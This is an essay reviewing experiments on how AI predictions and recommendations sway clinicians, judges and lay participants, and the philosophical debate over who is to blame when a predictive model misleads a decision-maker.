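How often a judge agrees with a model's output does not show how much the output influences the judge. Two judges might each reach decisions that match the output in 80 per cent of cases without seeing it. If one defers to the output in half of the remaining cases, that judge agrees with it 90 per cent of the time, while a judge who never defers still agrees 80 per cent of the time. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what each would have decided without the output. To detect automation bias, they also need cases where the output is wrong. The most informative comparison is between decisions made with a wrong output and decisions on similar cases made with no output.

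Some researchers compare each person's judgement before and after seeing the output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a measure from a review by Kate Goddard and colleagues that counts "negative consultations", in which someone changes a right answer to match a wrong output. This excludes mistakes the person would have made anyway. But committing to an answer first can make people more resistant to advice, good or bad, so the measure may understate the bias on a ward where clinicians see the score from the start. It also misses cases where a clinician never examines a patient because the score was low.

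Other measures instead overcount automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation study of breast imaging, counted a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

Even a well-measured bias doesn't mean that people would be better off without the system. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared readings of X-rays before and after participants saw an AI's verdict and a heatmap of the image. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *w* of cases, improves accuracy by *g* when right and reduces it by *l* when wrong. On average it helps if (1 − *w*)*g* > *wl*, or

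*w* < *g*/(*g* + *l*).

With these figures, the AI would improve average accuracy unless it was wrong more than 74 per cent of the time. Students gained 13.0 points when the AI was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, so for them the limit is about 58 per cent. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which few clinicians would accept, but it shows how a hospital could reasonably install a system knowing that it will lead some clinicians to make errors they would otherwise have avoided.

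### Wrong predictions in medical diagnosis

The largest effects come from mammography. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a grade for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones.

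These drops probably exaggerate the harm of a wrong suggestion. Nobody graded the images without a suggestion, so part of each drop may come from the help that correct suggestions gave. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the researchers invented the suggestions, so the study measured how radiologists responded to advice they believed came from an AI rather than to a product in use.

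Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did include a baseline. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

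About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. Some heatmaps highlighted features with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as low bone density, which an attentive reader might have taken as a warning. The biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw heatmaps. This was 2.3 points less than the drop among those who saw no heatmap, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95 per cent interval −2.7 to 7.2).

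By the same arithmetic, a system that gave users the ordinary model's predictions in four cases out of five and the biased models' predictions in the fifth would do about as much good as harm. That margin is much smaller than in the X-ray study, so whether a system helps overall depends heavily on the task.

More recent studies disagree about how much experience protects people. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of these wrongly marked scans as unremarkable when unaided, but only 23.3 per cent when they saw the marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent. Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3 per cent, unlike the veterans in Dratsch and colleagues' study,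 who were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. With only 30 ratings per group, the difference may be partly due to chance.

Omission errors can be just as large. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study in which ten readers examined 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion of cancer. Of the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the median reader found 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the tool. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these images slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods when they had the tool.

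False marks did not do the same damage. Among the 14 healthy cases that the tool marked, readers correctly cleared 21 per cent without the tool and 39 per cent with it. On one normal mammogram, the tool displayed scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six readers raised a false alarm on it unaided, and two did with the tool. Seeing a low score beside a shadow may have reassured them. Readers always did the aided round second, so practice may also have helped.

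None of these tools gave a recommendation. A BI-RADS grade is close to one, because doctors have standard responses to each grade, but the predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' study were only probabilities of a diagnosis. A system can therefore be descriptive, in Zeiser's sense, and still cause strong automation bias.

### Flags in place of recommendations

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of whether withholding the recommendation helps. In an online experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call was about a man having a mental health emergency, and participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.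 The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described him as Black or White, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group had no AI. The other four saw output from GPT-2, a language model that the researchers had trained to be either biased or unbiased. The biased version was much more likely to suggest police help if the man was Black or Muslim, and 2,000 short example sentences were enough to train this bias. Two of the four groups saw a recommendation, such as to call for police help. The other two saw a flag if the model had identified a risk of violence. A missing flag corresponded to a recommendation of medical help, so both formats carried the same information.

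The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and 2 means the odds of calling the police doubled. In the table, "AI" is the effect of an output pointing toward calling the police, "Black" compares Black with White men, and "Muslim" compares men described as Muslim with those whose religion the summary did not mention.

| Group | Clinicians: AI | Clinicians: Black | Clinicians: Muslim | Non-experts: AI | Non-experts: Black | Non-experts: Muslim |
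|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.84 | 0.85 | – | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased recommendation | 2.74 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.87 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased recommendation | 2.82 | 1.54 | 1.49 | 3.82 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Unbiased flag | 1.57 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 0.87 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

If a clinician would otherwise have a 40 per cent chance of calling the police in a certain case, a biased recommendation to do so would raise the chance to about 65 per cent and an unbiased flag to about 51 per cent, while a biased flag would have no clear effect. Participants who had no AI or saw biased flags treated the groups of men alike, as far as the study could detect. Those who saw biased recommendations called the police significantly more often for Black men and for Muslim men. Clinical training made no noticeable difference.

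The result is striking because the flag almost implied the recommendation. The instructions were to call the police if the man might be violent, and the flag marked him as possibly violent. Yet people responded quite differently when the screen displayed a recommendation to call the police. In Nadis (2022), *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam suggests that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a description lets people consider the situation for themselves.

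Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately and did not test whether the groups differed. Judging by the confidence intervals, the gap between formats in how far clinicians followed the biased model (2.82 against 0.87) is much too large to be chance. The gap in how they treated Black men (1.54 against 1.12) could easily be chance, because the intervals overlap widely (1.06 to 2.25 and 0.76 to 1.65). The corresponding gaps for Muslim men are more convincing. It is unclear why clinicians followed unbiased flags but ignored biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model pointed to the police so often that clinicians found this unreasonable.

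The web experiment has other limits. Nobody's safety depended on the answers, and participants had no queue of callers or supervisor. The summaries stated race and religion outright, for example by explaining that a man had not been drinking because he was a practising Muslim. The researchers acknowledge that a name, voice or photograph might have brought out prejudices that this wording did not. The cases also had no correct answers, so the study can show that participants with flags stayed even-handed, but not that they made good decisions. If they stayed even-handed mainly because they ignored the flags, then flags will also do little to help decision-makers when the model is right.

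### Recommendations in emergencies and in court

That burden matters most when people have little time. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 medical providers on 12 simulated cases of injured children. In each case, they had to decide under time pressure whether to give a blood transfusion and whether to call for neurosurgery. In some cases they had no AI. In others, a display gathered the vital signs and examination findings as a voice reported them. In the rest, the same display added a risk prediction and a recommendation when the report ended. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong, and the participants knew the system could make mistakes.

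The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI (95 per cent interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which could be chance (0.79 to 1.98). The direct comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive, although these estimates seem to favour recommendations. The risk prediction appeared only alongside the recommendation, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

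The timing of the answers also casts doubt on how much the recommendations helped. Participants settled most answers while the report was still playing. These early answers were right 64 per cent of the time in cases that would end with a recommendation and 55 per cent in cases with information alone, though the two displays were identical up to that point. Some of this gap arises because participants who corrected an early mistake after seeing the recommendation no longer counted as having answered early. But participants changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 16 of the 274 decisions where they stayed to see the recommendation. Some of the apparent benefit must have come from something else, perhaps differences between the cases.

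Wrong recommendations also did little harm, as participants saw 71 of them and switched to a wrong answer afterwards only twice. They had usually formed a view before the advice arrived, which may explain why they resisted it better than the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations. One surgeon objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data" and asked whose recommendations the system had learned from. Others worried about the legal consequences of overruling the system.

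A display can also influence a treatment plan without naming one. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, whose display of the risks for each treatment let clinicians infer a recommendation, asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating difficult cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Some of the AI information helped them resolve a contradiction in the evidence, some prompted them to consider an alternative, and some led them to prefer a certain plan. This suggests that influence varies by degree, with no sharp boundary between describing and prescribing. The study did not measure how often each kind of information led physicians into error, so it cannot show what degree of influence is dangerous.

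Recommendations can also affect a decision-maker who learns nothing from them. In 2011, Kentucky introduced a rule that judges should normally release defendants rated as low or moderate risk without demanding money for bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by the economist Alex Albright, compares cases that came with a lenient recommendation with similar cases that did not. In borderline cases, the recommendation made lenient decisions about 40 per cent more common. Albright argues that it made a visible mistake less damaging to the judge personally. If a released defendant attacks someone, the judge can point out that she followed the official advice.

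A recommendation of this kind changes the judge's decision threshold by changing *m*, the harm of failing to act as she experiences it. Suppose she assigns a harm of 1 to a needless detention and 9 to a release that ends in violence, and 3 of that 9 is damage to her own reputation. She detains defendants whose risk of violence is above 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If the recommendation protects her reputation, *m* falls to 6 and the threshold rises to 1/7, or about 0.14. She now releases a defendant with a risk of 0.12, even though her estimate of his risk has not changed. Reputation cannot explain Adam and colleagues' results, because their participants had none at stake, so recommendations probably affect decisions in more than one way.

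### How a bare probability can distort a decision

Showing people only *p*, without a recommendation, can still change how they weigh harms. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or granting government loans for home improvements. Some participants saw a risk score, which made their own estimates of risk more accurate but also changed how they turned a given estimate into a decision.

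In the bail cases, participants who saw scores became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan cases, they became more averse to risk in general and gave out 8.3 per cent less aid. No one had told them to care more about default or less about helping people repair their homes. Something similar could happen on a hospital ward. A clinician might privately put the risk for the woman with pneumonia at 12 per cent and be content to send her home. If a model then shows the same 12 per cent, the clinician has a precise figure for the risk but none for the benefit to the patient of sleeping in her own bed. If the clinician's threshold for admission drops from 20 to 10 per cent as a result, she will admit the patient even though the prediction matched her own estimate.

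The study weakens the assumption that a prediction affects only beliefs, although the participants were not judges or loan officers, and professionals may have firmer priorities.

Professionals also have trouble combining a probability with what they already know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw an AI's probabilities for a chest X-ray and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the probabilities did not consistently do so, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The probabilities helped when they were close to 0 or 100 percent and tended to make diagnoses worse when they were in between.

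The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent when they overlapped. A clinician using a discharge score can easily make the second mistake. Suppose a patient starts with a 10 per cent risk, which is odds of 1 to 9. The clinician notices that his oxygen level is low, which triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. The model also predicts 25 per cent, but it has used the same oxygen reading, so the right answer is still 25 per cent. If she treats the prediction as separate evidence and triples the odds again, she arrives at 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. To avoid this, she would have to know which of her observations the model had already used, which the screen doesn't show.

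Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless people can learn to correct these mistakes, a hospital would usually do better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have a radiologist use the AI. This is a problem for anyone who recommends predictions as a way to keep humans in charge, because the arrangement that formally best preserves human judgement may waste much of the information that the radiologist and the AI each provide.

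Predictions about the decision-maker can have a stranger effect. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held one dollar. The second held three dollars if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before the choice, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only the second.

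Across two experiments, telling people that an AI had predicted their choice more than tripled the odds that they would take only one box, leaving the dollar behind (odds ratio 3.39). In the larger experiment, 42 to 45 per cent did so, compared with 15.3 per cent when a random device filled the box. The supposed AI made no recommendation and revealed no prediction, and in fact it made no real predictions. In a later experiment, it always predicted that people would take both boxes, and participants saw after each round whether it had been right. Those who took only one box saw that it was wrong and saw no sign that it learned, yet 30.6 per cent of all participants still took only one box in the fifth round.

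Naito and Shirado do not call this irrational, since some theories of rational choice recommend taking one box when the predictor is reliable. The effect was not specific to AI. In written scenarios about jobs and phone contracts, predictions from human experts shifted choices somewhat more than predictions from an AI. We can learn little about the clinician from these experiments, because the clinician sees a prediction about someone else. They are more relevant to the patient. If the woman with pneumonia learns of a computer's prediction that she will be back within a week, she may plan around it.

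### Ignoring good predictions

People also reject outputs that would have helped them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants chose whether to be paid according to their own forecasts or a statistical model's. They forgave human mistakes more readily than the model's, and those who had seen the model forecast and err were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human.

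Decision-makers are especially likely to react this way to probabilities. If the model gives a patient a 12 per cent risk and he collapses at home, the clinician may feel that the model was wrong. But one patient's outcome can't show whether a model is calibrated. A clinician may start to disregard a well-calibrated model after seeing two such collapses, or trust a bad one after seeing none.

Decision-makers can be selective about which predictions they disregard. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants with the same moderate rating. Discretion allows a clinician to make allowances for someone who lives alone, but it also allows a judge to treat defendants with equal scores unequally.

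How much attention people pay to a system may depend on how often they see its output. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw the scores only in even-numbered cases. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Raji and Liu point out that people like to handle similar cases consistently, so a judge who has scores for only half of the cases might ignore them in all. In their example, a judge starts to follow the scores only once she has seen them in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60 per cent, a trial that provides scores in half of the cases will show no effect, but using them in every case will have a large one.

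The same paper models two ways in which responsiveness could fall. A decision-maker who receives too many high-risk warnings may run out of capacity to act on them, and one who learns of too many mistakes may lose trust. Both depend on choices made before the trial begins, including the cut-off for a warning. If a hospital lowers the cut-off to catch more patients, its clinicians may therefore respond to fewer warnings, including fewer correct ones.

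Departing from a score is sometimes the right response. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examines a natural experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who answer calls about possible child abuse decide which reports to investigate. A model gives them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be removed from home. For a time, a technical fault fed the model some incorrect inputs, so the staff saw scores that were too high or too low without knowing about the fault. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been.

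The staff changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one. This held even for the highest scores, which called for an investigation unless a supervisor approved an exception. These findings are some of the best evidence that people can catch a model's mistakes, because they come from professionals making real decisions. However, they cover one office and one kind of fault, and the staff still followed some wrong scores.

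### Advice about what to believe

Two of the strongest studies appear to conflict. Biased flags did not sway Adam and colleagues' participants, but biased probabilities badly misled Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians. Neither system recommended an action. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians how probable pneumonia was, and the screen showed a figure for that, so clinicians could complete the task by accepting it. Adam and colleagues asked participants whom to send, which they still had to decide for themselves after seeing a flag for violence.

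A prediction works like a recommendation about what to believe. Leaving out the recommended action may protect the step from belief to action against automation bias, but it doesn't protect the belief itself. The discharge clinician might still set the ratio of *m* to *h* herself but take her estimate of *p* from the model. Whether she is excused if that estimate is wrong is a separate question.

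Green and Chen's results do not fit this division neatly, because their scores changed how people weighed the risk as well as how they estimated it. The two findings may be compatible if a number draws more attention to a risk than a flag does, but no experiment described here has compared numbers with flags. The studies also differ on whether a recommendation's greater influence is harmful. It spread a biased model's prejudice in the hotline experiment, may have saved simulated patients in the trauma experiment, and led Kentucky judges to release more people, as the legislature intended. A recommendation increases the effect of the system's errors as well as its correct outputs, so the case for withholding one is strongest where errors are common or fall on a particular group.

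Format may also matter less than what else the decision-maker knows. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had only the image, which was also the supposed AI's only input. The staff in Allegheny County had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds for doubting a score that did not fit. The trauma team members, who rarely followed wrong advice, had usually reached their own answer before the advice appeared. A hospital that wants its clinicians to notice when a prediction of 12 per cent is wrong might therefore gain more from having them examine the patient before they see the prediction than from keeping the word "discharge" off the screen, though they would probably also resist some correct predictions.

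## Is anyone to blame when a prediction misleads?

A 70-year-old man has been in hospital for four days with a urinary infection when the discharge model puts his risk of deteriorating at 0.04. The clinician sends him home. Two days later he comes back in septic shock and dies. His pulse had been normal, which lowered his predicted risk. But he was taking beta blockers for his heart, and these drugs can keep the pulse slow while an infection gets worse. The clinician had seen them on his drug chart and assumed the model took them into account. The company had left patients' regular medicines out of the inputs. With them, his predicted risk would have been about 0.25.

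His family ask whether anyone is to blame, which is a question about accountability. The death alone doesn't show that anybody made a mistake, because some patients who score 0.04 will deteriorate even if the model is calibrated. A doctor who reached the same estimate from good evidence without software would not be to blame for those cases. But this man's score was low for a bad reason, and the clinician would have seen the problem if she had known that reason.

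### Matthias's argument

The best-known argument that nobody may be to blame dates from 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. This requires that they knew the particular facts, were free to decide, and had suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who has control. The manufacturer uses it to specify how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
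3. A learning machine acts without human intervention and changes its own rules as it works, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict everything it will do.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias contrasted this with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had been adjusting its own settings since it went into service. Matthias thought the gap in responsibility would keep widening because society would not give up such machines.

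The discharge model only predicts, and a clinician decides whether to send the patient home, so the premise that the machine acts without human intervention is false here. The clinician could have kept the man in hospital by not signing the form, so she had as much control over his discharge as she did before the hospital bought the software. The model also stopped learning before the hospital installed it, so its rules do not change while it is in use.

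Matthias briefly considered having a human expert verify a program's output and take responsibility for it. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for rural areas without a senior pathologist. He objected that nobody would need the program if an expert were available to check each diagnosis. That doesn't always hold for predictive models, since a hospital may buy one to add to what its experts know. But if the clinician has to work out every patient's risk from scratch before trusting the score, the score still saves her no work. If she doesn't, she controls the discharge without being able to catch the model's mistakes.

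### Knowing what one is doing

The gap may return because Matthias's definition of control includes knowledge of the facts. A clinician who does not know why the model gave a patient 0.04 cannot tell when to distrust it. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant descriptions.

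Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a human resources manager who rejects April, a Black applicant, because a hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but it is officially accredited, so Herbert has good grounds for thinking it fair. He knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not to blame for the discrimination, since his ignorance is not his fault. Similarly, the clinician knew that she was discharging a patient with a low score but did not know that the patient had a hidden infection.

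Herbert's position is worse if he disagrees with the system. Suppose he has read the applications himself and put April in his top three because of her work experience, her grades at Yale and her command of a foreign language, but the system has left her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues think it would be arbitrary either to follow the system or to overrule it. In their view, the system's advice is pointless if Herbert agrees with it or has conclusive reasons of his own, and because it is unexplained, it undermines his responsibility if he disagrees without conclusive reasons.

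Baum and colleagues propose that systems should give reasons, including which facts counted for or against an applicant, how heavily, and whether one fact cancelled another. Herbert could then find out whether he disagrees with the system about the facts or about what they show. Less detailed explanations may not tell him this. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the system's explanation is that it would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. Herbert still cannot tell whether the bribe counted against April's character or merely made her Yale degree worthless as evidence. Because many models contain nothing like a list of reasons, Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that behaves similarly in cases close to April's, and taking the reasons from that model.

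They also explain why it matters to have someone to blame. A manager who can expect blame has a motive to decide carefully. Without anyone to blame, April would be in the same position as the victim of a natural disaster, which seems unjust when so many people helped to build and use the system that harmed her.

### Reasons behind a bare probability

Part of this argument does not apply to a system that only predicts. Suppose Herbert's software had reported a 70 per cent chance that April would leave within a year. He would have had the information that the recommendation did not give him, and could have decided whether one excellent year was worth the trouble of hiring again. A prediction can itself be a reason for acting, so a user who receives one already has some of what Baum and colleagues ask for.

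But Herbert still would not know why the figure was 70 per cent, or whether the model had learned from firms that drove Black women out. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, doubt that a clinician could confidently spot an error in a system that the hospital uses because it is supposed to outperform her. They think this also applies, "perhaps to a lesser extent", to systems that only present probabilities.

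Some arithmetic shows why the extent may be smaller. Suppose the clinician had thought the man looked ill and put his risk at 0.25, while the screen showed 0.04. If *w* is her confidence that the model's figure is the right one and not her own, she should treat his risk as

0.04*w* + 0.25(1 − *w*).

With the 9:1 threshold of 0.10, she should send him home only if *w* is above about 71 per cent. With her colleague's 4:1 threshold of 0.20, about 24 per cent is enough. If her own estimate had been 0.08, she could have ignored the disagreement, because both figures would have been below her threshold. She could not have worked this out from the recommendation "send home" alone, because she would not have known how low a risk it was based on.

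So if she disagrees with a probability, her choice need not be arbitrary, as long as she has some basis for *w*. Baum and colleagues concede that track records sometimes provide one. They add that a person and a system may have equally good records, and that it is often hard to establish who was right, for example about which applicant was best. This is easier for a hospital, which can find out within a week whether a discharged patient has died or returned. But a track record gives *w* only for a typical patient. For this man, learning that the score depended on his pulse might have lowered *w* from 90 per cent to almost nothing.

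So the argument from ignorance survives in a narrower form. The clinician may need the software's reasons to decide whether to believe 0.04, though not to decide how bad a collapse at home would be. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina gives an example with no recommendation. Someone is deciding whether to adopt an animal they cannot see, and a program with a high reported success rate gives the percentage chance that it is a dog. The program has learned to recognise wolves by the snow in their photographs, so it may take a wolf on grass for a dog. Babushkina thinks that anyone who uses such a figure has a duty to ask whether it is a good reason for acting, which includes asking how the program arrived at it. She does not conclude that ignorance excuses the user.

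Explanations help only if people can use them. Heatmaps did not clearly protect the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study from biased predictions. Baum and colleagues could reply that a heatmap shows which part of an image affected the prediction, but not why. If fuller explanations helped just as little, showing one beside the 0.04 would be a poor reason to say the clinician should have known better.

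### Relying on what one cannot explain

Doctors already rely on much that they cannot explain. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, and Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, discuss the philosopher Alex London's view that doctors' judgement is often opaque because it mixes experience, associations and evidence about causes. London thinks testing a model's accuracy is more important than making it explainable. Bleher and Braun compare this with patients taking medicines without knowing the biochemistry, and clinicians using scanning software without knowing how it processes the image.

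This is a good defence of the clinician. If the hospital had tested the model thoroughly on patients like hers, it was reasonable for her to rely on it. But the defence doesn't identify anyone else to blame. Tests also mainly measure average accuracy, so the model could be very accurate overall and still fail for people on beta blockers if nobody had checked its results for them separately. Giubilini reports that Benjamin Lang and colleagues also object that saying a doctor fulfilled her duty of care by using the best available tool assumes that this tool is good enough.

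Whether the man's death reveals a responsibility gap depends partly on whether a human in the model's place would have been to blame. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) adopts Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which requires that nobody is fully responsible for what a machine did, although a normal person who did the same would have been. Suppose a colleague had estimated the man's risk at 4 per cent after forgetting to consider his medicines. The colleague would probably be to blame. The model cannot be, so there seems to be a gap unless someone at the company or the hospital was at fault. Read strictly, Himmelreich's definition could cover only machines that decide and act, and the discharge model does neither, but the family would have the same complaint even if the case didn't fit the definition.

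### Blame for choosing to rely

Sceptics about responsibility gaps try to trace the harm to an earlier choice. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to deal with new technology. According to Bleher and Braun, one of his comparisons is with pet owners, whom we hold responsible for damage their animals do even when the owners had no direct control over them. Giubilini also attributes to him the point that opacity is simply something to consider before using a tool. The clinician knew that she could not see why the model gave 0.04, so if she relied on it anyway, she chose to take that risk.

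Munch and colleagues count Königs among the sceptics, along with Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp. They connect this scepticism with the idea that somebody always decided to introduce the system, and they compare that decision with a drunk driver's decision to drink. The driver may have no control over the car when it crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to that earlier decision.

Tracing works for the drunk driver because he did something wrong at the start. A clinician who relies on a well-tested model may have done nothing wrong, in which case we cannot trace the death to an earlier fault. Baum and colleagues make a similar point about developers and buyers, since even the best system anyone could have built may go wrong in rare cases that nobody could have foreseen. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp accept that such harms occur but do not count them as responsibility gaps. In their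 view, as Munch and colleagues describe it, either someone is indirectly responsible or the harm is blameless.

The clinician may also have had little choice about using the model. Smith and colleagues imagine that the body that advises Britain's health service on treatments has approved a system, the hospital has bought it and expects staff to use it, the clinician's insurer expects the same, and the patient has asked for it. The clinician could still refuse, but it would be difficult, so her decision to use the system is weaker grounds for blame than the driver's decision to drink.

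People who say that doctors remain accountable sometimes mean something weaker than blame. In the sense Giubilini discusses, a doctor can be accountable for harming a patient even if she did nothing wrong, because preventing such harm is part of her professional role. She is like Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own but still owes the family an explanation. Giubilini concludes that there is no responsibility gap only if responsibility means a duty of this kind. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few, but he too means people who owe an answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) use a separate term, culpability, for blame. The dead man's family could receive honest explanations from the clinician, the hospital and the company, and still have nobody they could fairly blame.

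### Negligence

Often, though, someone has been negligent, meaning that they failed to take reasonable care. A clinician who did not know that the score was wrong is still negligent if she skipped reasonable precautions that would have revealed the danger. If she had signed the form without visiting a patient who was shivering and confused, she would be to blame however opaque the model was. She would also be to blame if she had used it on a group of patients for whom the company had warned her it was unreliable. Baum and colleagues are troubled by cases in which the user took reasonable care and the system still misled her.

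One standard of reasonable care is the Bolam test from English law, which Giubilini mentions. A doctor meets it if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors in the field accepts as proper. Giubilini suggests that a doctor could defend herself by showing that the software was better at diagnosis than she was. But the test depends on an accepted practice, and Smith and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that clinicians would have to use their own judgement until their professions issued guidance on AI. When a tool is new, nobody may know how much checking is reasonable.

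Rosen and Zimmerman, who trace all blame back to knowing wrongdoing, would excuse many negligent people, including a clinician who never thought of reading the drug chart. FitzPatrick's stricter view seems more plausible for professionals. Few people would excuse a surgeon who forgot to remove a swab from a patient.

### Responsibility without a clear owner

Bleher and Braun think the debate focuses too much on responsibility gaps. They argue that AI diffuses responsibility, meaning that several people could bear it and nobody has settled which of them does. Their example is a "digital tumour board", a neural network that scores possible treatments for breast cancer to support the specialists who normally meet to discuss them. If it recommends surgery for a patient whose health makes an operation too risky, the physician, the hospital and the developers are among those who might be responsible.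 Responsibility already overlaps in this way in German hospitals, where a department head, the management and the attending physician may all have to answer for one bad outcome. In Bleher and Braun's view, a gap appears only when people manage the diffusion badly, for example when each of them waits for someone else to act, like bystanders in an emergency.

This helps to explain why a hospital may fail to find the person at fault, but it doesn't mean there always is one. If everyone took reasonable care and nobody thought of beta blockers, reorganising after the man's death can't make anyone guilty of it. Bleher and Braun's advice is more useful beforehand. The hospital could appoint a pharmacist to find out which medicines might distort the scores, and the pharmacist would then be to blame if they neglected the task.

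### The value of having nobody to blame

A few philosophers think it is sometimes good if nobody is to blame. John Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they can relieve people of responsibility for tragic choices. Munch and colleagues extend the idea to ordinary decisions. They imagine a government that can have either officials or an AI system decide who receives financial aid, where both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes. If an official wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant loses the aid and the official becomes a wrongdoer, who may suffer guilt or punishment.

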